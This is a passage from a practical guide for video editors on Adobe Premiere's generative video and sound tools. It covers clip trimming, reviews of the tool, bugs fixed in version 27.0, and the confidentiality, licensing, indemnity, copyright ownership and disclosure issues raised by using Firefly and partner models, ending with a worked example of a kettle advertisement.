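The start of a generated clip may be its weakest part. In their test with untrained viewers, Zhang and colleagues removed the first 20 frames of every clip, partly to exclude faults that appear as a clip begins. An editor can do the same with a five-second clip at 24 frames per second, because the remaining 100 frames last just under 4.2 seconds and still fill the four-second gap. A four-second clip would be too short for the gap after trimming. Trimming the start is also the wrong choice when the first frame has to match a particular still.

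If a cut still feels abrupt, the editor can start the ringing half a second before the picture changes. The sound gives viewers a reason for the cut, and they pay less attention to small differences between the shots.

### Hands-on tests and demonstrations

ProVideo Coalition published one of the few first-hand tests of the tool's video. Its reviewer tried the July beta and got mixed results, even with reference frames. The reviewer blamed prompt-based video in general rather than Premiere, saying that the same thing happens in any generative tool and that users often have to "prompt and hope for the best". The reviewer doesn't give the number of attempts or name the models that produced the failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

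The reviewer's higher hopes for sound effects were a prediction about other editors' work. They seem reasonable for single effects but don't extend to the automatic soundscapes, some of which ProVideo Coalition found out of sync in September.

According to the review, social media creators will use the tool "all the time" and even look for reasons to, while editors of broadcast network series probably won't use it at all. Everyone else will fall somewhere in between. This fits the checks above, since a clip that people watch once on a phone gets much less scrutiny. But network editors may also lack permission to use the tool, which better models wouldn't change.

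Articles based on Adobe's demonstrations are more enthusiastic. Digital Camera World's *Nearly nine in ten creators accelerate the growth of their business* describes a demonstration in which an Adobe presenter sampled a few desert clips and generated a drone shot. The shot appeared to show the same landscape and matched the real footage's colour treatment. The writer acknowledged that Adobe had chosen the examples. A wide desert view is also a favourable subject, because viewers don't know the exact shape of anything in it.

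The sound in that demonstration was less convincing. Some of a rally car's gear changes sounded odd, and its tyres squealed far too loudly for a dirt track. The writer was still impressed and thought the tool would suit rough edits and first drafts.

Creative Bloq and Digital Camera World's *Adobe Premiere can now sync your cameras, generate soundtracks* (2026) also relied on Adobe's presentations for their November reports. Such reports show what the tool can do when it works well, but they can't show how many attempts Adobe discarded first.

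### Faults that version 27.0 fixed

Some bad results come from Premiere, not the model. Adobe's release notes for version 27.0 list the following faults as fixed. The notes describe the symptoms, and the second column gives the likely consequences.

| Symptom before 27.0 | Likely consequence | What to do in an older version |
|---|---|---|
| Premiere kept using the old reference frame after the editor chose a new one | Credits wasted on a clip with the wrong guide | Compare the clip with the chosen frame |
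| The live preview was wrong during sampling, and thumbnails gave a blank preview | The wrong frame goes to the model | Note the timecode before sampling |
| Reference images from the user's device didn't reach the Image References bin | A colleague can't find them | Import them by hand |
| Web items in the generation history lacked reference-frame data | Nobody can see what guided the clip | Keep the stills with the project |
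| Placeholders stayed after credits ran out | An unfinished shot reaches the export | Look for them on the timeline |
| Turning on audio for a silent clip and regenerating caused problems | The new version is unreliable | Add the sound separately |
| The tool accepted ranges on unsupported tracks, such as 5.1 | The generation may fail | Use a stereo track |
| The tool could draw in the wrong place on Windows | The range isn't where the editor expects | Check both ends before generating |
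| Collect Files left out media made by Generative Extend | The copied project has missing shots | Copy the "Adobe Premiere Captured and Generated" folder by hand |

Three smaller faults mostly slowed users down. The model menu could stay open and block other applications, the tool didn't always close after a request for sound effects, and Premiere could fail to show the file name of a recorded voice guide.

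The reference-frame fault is the most troublesome because it stops the first remedy for a mismatched telephone from working. An editor could replace a poor frame with a good one, get the same wrong handset again and conclude that the model was no use. The fault is easy to spot with a first frame, because the clip opens on the old picture. There is no such test for a general reference. Adobe's notes don't give a workaround, but drawing a new range and adding only the new frame may avoid the problem.

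Version 26.5.3, the latest update to the older version, also came out in November but fixes none of these faults. It does fix another that can affect generated clips. Before this update, Premiere could omit masked effects on scaled clips when exporting at reduced resolution. A telephone shot that the editor had enlarged to fit the frame could then lose a local colour correction in the finished file. Watching the export as well as the timeline would reveal this.

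Some editors will have to stay on 26.5 for now, because version 27.0 won't start on a computer with less than the minimum graphics memory.

### Choosing another repair

| Repair | Better when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Generated shot | The shot is brief, nobody can film it, and viewers won't study it | It may not match the real place or object |
| Stock footage | The subject is real but general, such as a city at night | It won't show this telephone or this kitchen |
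| New shoot | A known person, product or prop fills the frame | It needs time, access and the original objects |
| Recut | The story is clear without the missing shot | It changes the rhythm of the scene |
| Generative Extend | A good shot ends a moment too soon | It adds two seconds of picture at most |

Generative Extend is usually the safer generative tool when either could work. PetaPixel reached a similar verdict on the February 2025 beta in *Premiere Pro’s AI ‘Generative Extend’ Is Surprisingly Good and Actually Useful* (2025), writing that Firefly's text-to-video generator left "a lot to be desired". Both tools have changed since then. In version 27.0, Generative Extend can also make the extra frames that a transition needs. A dissolve requires two shots to overlap, and a clip used right up to its last frame has no spare frames for the overlap.

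In the kitchen scene, a recut is worth trying first. The editor closes the gap, holds on the woman as she looks up, runs the sound of the telephone under the shot and cuts to her lifting the receiver. If the shot of her looking up is too short, Generative Extend can lengthen it. If the scene still needs the close-up of the telephone, the surest way to get the right one is to film four seconds of it, provided the production still has the telephone and can get back into the kitchen.

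## Rights, confidentiality and disclosure

The telephone close-up may look right and still be impossible to deliver. The editor has to know whether the production's material may go to outside servers, whether the clip is safe to use commercially, who owns it, and whether the production must disclose how it was made. The editor has to answer the first question before generating anything, because no one can take back a frame once Premiere has uploaded it.

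### May the material leave the building?

Adobe says the cloud models need the prompt and any reference files, so the tool always sends these off the user's computer. It presumably sends any vocal guide too, since the model needs the recording to follow it.

| Material | When it goes to the cloud | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | With every video clip and sound effect | A plot twist, a character's name, an unannounced product |
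| Reference frame | When the editor attaches one | Actors, sets, or a client's name in a review watermark |
| Vocal guide | When the editor records one | The editor's voice and anyone talking nearby |
| Up to 15 seconds of picture | Probably when generating a soundscape | The scene itself |

Adobe promises that neither it nor its partners will train AI models on this material. Adobe says it offers a partner model only if the developer or hosting company agrees to this by contract.

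A confidentiality agreement, however, usually restricts who may receive the material. If it bars disclosure to third parties, uploading a frame may breach it even though nobody trains a model on the frame. With Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, the recipients also include the models' Chinese developers. Adobe's FAQ gives no deadline for Adobe or a partner to delete a frame, so a client who needs one should ask for it in writing.

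The beta carries an extra risk because Adobe (2025) reserves the right, in its General Terms of Use, to analyse beta users' content to improve its products. This can include review by a person, even if the user has opted out of such analysis in released programs. The only way to refuse is to stop using the beta. This appears to conflict with the beta FAQ, in which Adobe promises to use prompts and frames only to generate the requested clip. Because the terms are the contract, a careful editor would assume they apply. Adobe also promises in the terms not to review files stored only on the user's own device, so the risk is mainly to what the tool uploads. Editors can avoid the beta clause by using the released version, except for features still labelled beta.

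Frames that show people need more care. Adobe's (2026) generative AI terms require users who upload personal information to follow privacy law and get any legally required consent. The general terms also forbid uploading health information, biometric data and legally protected information about children. A frame from a hospital documentary could therefore be prohibited even if the hospital has no objection. In the kitchen drama, a photograph of the telephone alone is a safer reference than the wide shot that includes the actress.

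A company with a business plan can access and keep the content in its employees' and freelancers' profiles. A freelancer who uses one agency's account for another client's job could therefore expose that client's frames to the agency.

The simplest solution is to get permission that names the material and everyone who will receive it. For example, the editor could write, "We would like to send two stills of the empty kitchen to Adobe and Google to generate a four-second shot." A vague question about "using AI" may get a yes from someone who didn't realise pictures would leave the company.

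### What "commercially safe" means

Adobe describes Firefly as "designed to be commercially safe" because it trains the models on licensed and public domain content. When the video model entered public beta, Televisual reported that the licensed content included Adobe Stock, the company's library of photographs and footage, and that Adobe did not train on its customers' content. Adobe can, however, train on work that people submit to sell through Adobe Stock.

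A model trained without images of a famous cartoon character is less likely to generate one by accident. But Adobe's phrase "designed to be" is not a guarantee, and Adobe's generative AI terms disclaim any warranty that a clip won't violate someone else's rights. The editor can also introduce a rights problem through the prompt or a reference frame, for example one that shows a poster on the kitchen wall. Digital Production considers Adobe's description a vendor's claim that can't replace a production's own clearance process.

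Two disputes have tested the claim about training. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported in *Adobe's "Ethical" Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* that about 5 per cent of the images used to train Firefly were AI-generated. Contributors had made some of them with Midjourney, a rival image generator, and uploaded them to Adobe Stock. Adobe replied that these images were a small part of the collection, and that it moderates every submission to keep out protected characters, logos and references to artists' names. Moderation can catch recognisable characters, but it doesn't change how another company trained the generator that made an image. The report was about Firefly's image model, which came before the video model.

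The other dispute was over consent. PetaPixel's *He Tried to Stop Adobe From Training its AI* (2026) covers Gerald Carter, whose company, Diversity Photos, had supplied pictures to Adobe Stock since 2018. Carter found that Adobe had trained Firefly on the whole archive, and in June 2023 he asked Adobe to remove the pictures. In October, Adobe replied that the 2018 agreement already allowed AI training. It later offered a fee, which Carter rejected, and Adobe won the arbitration that followed.

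That result supports Adobe's claim that it had a licence. It also shows that "licensed" can mean a contract signed five years before Firefly existed by someone who never expected it to cover AI. That may satisfy a client that only wants to avoid lawsuits, but it may not satisfy one that has promised its customers "ethically sourced" pictures.

More recently, investors sued Adobe's executives and directors, accusing them of concealing the use of copyrighted material to create AI tools, according to *Adobe Faces Derivative Claims For AI Copyright Infringement* (Price, June 2026). The allegations concern how the leaders ran the company, so even a win for the investors wouldn't establish that a particular Firefly clip infringes copyright.

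### Who pays if somebody sues

An indemnity is a promise to defend a customer against a legal claim and pay the resulting costs. Adobe has one for Firefly and, since 8 May 2026, a separate one for some partner models. The partner-model indemnity appears in Adobe's *Creative Partner Models Overview* (2026), and its conditions are in Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage (2026v1)* (2026).

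| | Firefly | Partner models |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | Teams and enterprise customers whose Creative Cloud Pro Plus or Edition 4 plan includes it | Customers with certain licences, such as Creative Cloud Edition 4 with Premium Stock |
| Models | Adobe's own | Google's and OpenAI's image and video models |
| Rights covered | Copyright, trademark, publicity and privacy | Copyright, moral rights, patents and trade secrets |
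| What triggers it | A claim or a lawsuit | A lawsuit only |
| Beta features | Excluded | Excluded |

Editors on individual plans get neither. Of the video models in Premiere, the partner indemnity could cover Google's Veo and Gemini Omni Flash but not Kling, Luma, Runway or Seedance.

Adobe's *Eligible Firefly Features* (2025) lists video made from text or images, and sound effects made from text or a voice. It excludes anything made in a program labelled "beta", so clips from the July version of the tool were not covered. Adobe still allows commercial use of Firefly's beta output unless the product states otherwise.

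The indemnity also applies only to listed programs. In October 2024, Adobe (2024) listed Photoshop, Express, InDesign and Lightroom, but not Premiere. Adobe has since made Premiere's Generative Extend feature eligible, so Premiere is probably on the list now. A company planning to rely on the indemnity should confirm this.

Even eligible customers may find the cover narrow. The published Firefly terms limit Adobe's liability to US$10,000 for each output or claim, which would cover little of the cost of a copyright case. Adobe also excludes claims that arise from changing a clip, combining it with other material or using it in a particular context, all of which editors routinely do.

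Suppose a designer claims that the generated telephone copies a protected design. The editor has only warmed the colour, so the editor's company could argue that the claim arises from the clip itself. If the editor has added a telephone company's logo and that company complains, the claim arises from the addition, and Adobe won't pay. Cases between these two are open to dispute. Keeping the untouched file in the generation folder at least lets the editor's company show what the model produced.

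The indemnity may not protect the client either. It covers use by the Adobe customer and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control. An advertiser isn't normally an affiliate of the agency it hires.

Under the general terms, users must also compensate Adobe for claims arising from their content, and Adobe counts generated clips as the user's content. A freelancer could therefore have to compensate Adobe for a claim over a generated clip, even if Adobe gives them no protection.

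### Partner models and the lawsuits against their makers

Adobe doesn't describe partner models as "commercially safe", and users have to decide whether one is suitable for the job. In Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'*, an Adobe spokesperson said customers who want commercially safe content use partner models to explore ideas. The writer doubted that most people would notice the difference between the Firefly app, which offers many companies' models, and Adobe's own Firefly models. Premiere lists Firefly and partner models in the same menu.

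For ordinary users, Adobe treats partner models as third-party services that it provides for convenience and can withdraw at any time. For enterprise customers, Adobe counts the models as part of its own products, and the customer's existing agreement with Adobe covers use of the models.

ByteDance, the maker of Seedance, has faced the most public dispute. Soon after Seedance 2.0 launched in February 2026, users were sharing generated videos of invented endings to *Game of Thrones* and a fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. Disney, Warner Bros., Netflix and other studios threatened legal action. The Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'* (2026) reported that the Motion Picture Association then sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company. ByteDance said it was strengthening its safeguards. *ByteDance agrees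 to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (Chen, 2026) reported that by August the company had signed a memorandum of understanding with the association to protect the studios' work. Better safeguards may make characters such as Superman harder to generate, but they don't give editors permission to use those characters.

Makers of video models also face lawsuits over training:

- **ByteDance.** On 2 October 2026, a California judge allowed a suit over millions of YouTube videos to continue, according to Atkins (2026), in *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) names an older model, MagicVideo, among those at issue.
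- **Runway.** A New York judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action over YouTube videos, as Lidgett (2026), in *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*, reported on 2 November. Runway is also a defendant in a case about at least 100,000 car photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*, but that one concerns image generators.

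The YouTube cases depend on how the companies obtained the videos. US law forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. In a parallel case, described in TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*, Apple argued that downloading the videos doesn't bypass anything because anyone can watch them. The judge disagreed because YouTube's measures limit how people may access the videos. That ruling, like those against ByteDance and Runway, lets the case proceed but doesn't find the company liable.

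These plaintiffs are suing the companies that built the models, not the editors who used them. An editor's more immediate risk is publishing a clip that looks too much like someone else's film, character or product, because the rights holder can pursue whoever publishes it. A lawsuit over training could still disrupt a project if a settlement forced a company to withdraw its model. The editor would still have the finished telephone clip but couldn't generate a matching shot for a sequel.

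### Who owns the clip?

Adobe claims no ownership of what its users make. In its enterprise terms for generative AI, which Adobe's *Main Terms* (2026) dates to 31 July, Adobe (2026) states that the customer owns the output but warns that the law may not protect it. A contract can stop Adobe from claiming the telephone clip, but it can't create a copyright that would stop strangers from copying it. Under the general terms, the company owns what an editor makes on a business account.

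Copyright protects what a human author creates. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that with current tools, a prompt alone doesn't give the user enough control over the result to be its author. A prompt describes ideas, and the model determines how they are expressed. The Office also rejected the argument that repeatedly rewriting the prompt and regenerating amounts to authorship. An editor who generated the telephone clip twenty times and carefully chose the best version would still not hold copyright in it.

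People can have rights in other parts of the work. If someone supplies their own drawing or photograph and it remains recognisable in the output, they keep their rights in the recognisable parts. Creative changes to the output can qualify for protection, and so can a creative arrangement of generated and human-made material.

The leading court case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, is consistent with this but narrower. A federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so the courts didn't have to decide how much control a person writing detailed prompts would need to count as its author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

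For the kitchen drama, the practical effect is small. The script, performances, filmed shots and edit all have human authors, so the production can protect the film. The four-second telephone clip probably has no protection of its own, so somebody could reuse it elsewhere, but they couldn't copy the scene around it. If the editor started from a set photograph, the production's rights in that photograph would cover whatever remains visible. Trimming the clip and correcting its colour would probably add little protection.

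The limits of copyright are a bigger problem when the generated material is the valuable part of the work. A company that generates its mascot from a prompt may be unable to use copyright to stop a competitor from copying the mascot's appearance, although trademark law might help. Anyone registering a film for copyright in the United States should identify any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim.

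Adobe also bars owners from using generated clips to train or test another AI system, a restriction they may not expect. A client who plans to train or test its own model on its finished advertisements needs to know this before approving a generated shot.

### Content Credentials on export

Content Credentials work like a signed label inside a file. They follow the C2PA standard, named after the coalition that wrote it. The label can record which program made the file and whether AI contributed. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the content, so software can detect later changes.

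An editor sets preferences once on Adobe's Content Authenticity website, and Premiere applies them during export. According to Adobe, the controls are in Export Settings, and the credentials can also include linked social media accounts and a preference about AI training. Adobe's policy for Firefly is to add credentials when a project includes any generated asset, so one four-second insert should be enough to require them. Credentials can also identify partner models.

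The label is easy to lose. Many websites convert uploaded videos and discard the metadata, and other editing or conversion programs may do the same. A screen recording copies the picture without the label. If the drama's broadcaster makes a new file for transmission, viewers may receive it without credentials even if the editor did everything correctly. Missing credentials therefore don't show that a film was made without AI.

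Adobe forbids users to remove the label. The enterprise terms prohibit removing it "intentionally", but the terms for other users don't include that word. Adobe probably didn't have ordinary conversion for television in mind, though keeping the original export is sensible. The editor can check the original and converted files with a public Content Credentials viewer and list the generated shots in the delivery notes. The prompt record behind the AI badge helps in writing that list, but it stays in the Premiere project when the film is delivered.

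### Must the production tell anyone?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark generated video and sound in a form that software can detect. It requires deployers, the people and companies that use the systems professionally, to disclose deepfakes. The deployers' duty began on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July kept that date but gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marking. Both duties now apply, and they can also apply to a production outside the EU if people in the EU see the result.

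The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so not every generated shot is one. A generated street that a documentary presents as footage of a real riot fits the definition. The telephone is harder to classify because it imitates a real prop but appears in a drama, which viewers don't take as a record of events. For clearly artistic or fictional works, the Act allows a lighter disclosure that doesn't spoil the viewing. A line in the closing credits would be a cautious choice.

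Commissioners can demand more than the law does. In *Using Generative AI in Content Production* (2025), Netflix asks its production partners to tell their Netflix contact about any planned use. That may be enough if all of these conditions hold:

- The output doesn't closely copy recognisable material that the production doesn't own.
- The tool doesn't store, reuse or train on the production's material.
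- The work takes place in a secure company environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and won't be in the final delivery.
- The AI doesn't replace or create performances, or union-covered work, without consent.

If any answer is no or uncertain, the production needs further guidance and may need written approval. A Veo placeholder of the telephone, made on a company account, could meet the conditions if Netflix is satisfied with how Adobe and Google store the data. The same clip would fail the fourth condition if it were used in the finished episode. The July beta would have been a poor choice even for the placeholder, because Adobe's right to analyse beta content conflicts with the second condition.

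### One clip for an advertisement

A freelance editor with an individual Adobe plan is cutting a 20-second advertisement for a kettle that goes on sale in spring. The client wants a four-second shot of rain running down a kitchen window. The editor plans to generate it with Kling 3.0, starting from a frame of the advertisement that shows the kettle beside the window.

**Confidentiality.** The editor's contract forbids showing the kettle to outsiders before the launch. The planned frame would go to Adobe and to Kling's developer, so the editor can't use it without the client's consent. A photograph of the editor's own window would work just as well, with a prompt that doesn't mention the kettle or the brand. The editor should still ask the client first, because some clients don't allow AI tools at all.

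**Commercial risk.** Adobe doesn't indemnify the editor for this shot, because the editor has an individual plan and Adobe doesn't cover Kling on any plan. If the contract makes the editor guarantee that every shot is free of legal problems, the editor carries that risk alone. The client could agree in writing to exclude this shot from the guarantee. Switching to Firefly would let the editor give the client a better answer about what the model was trained on, but the editor would still have no indemnity. The picture is low risk as long as nobody can make out a logo or a famous building through the glass.

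**Ownership.** The contract also transfers the copyright in the advertisement to the client. The editor can transfer any rights in the edit and the window photograph, but probably has no copyright in the generated rain, so a competitor could copy the rain alone. A client who wants an exclusive shot should pay someone to film a wet window, which is inexpensive.

**Disclosure.** The advertisement will run in Germany, so the EU rules apply. Generated rain on an anonymous window probably doesn't need a label, because it is unlikely to mislead anybody. A generated shot of the real kettle boiling in ten seconds, however, could count as a deepfake. If the kettle actually takes two minutes, the claim would be false even with an AI label.

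The editor exports with Content Credentials but expects the television version to lose them, so the delivery notes include the line "Shot 6, 11 to 15 seconds: rain on window, generated in Premiere with Kling 3.0 from the editor's own photograph."
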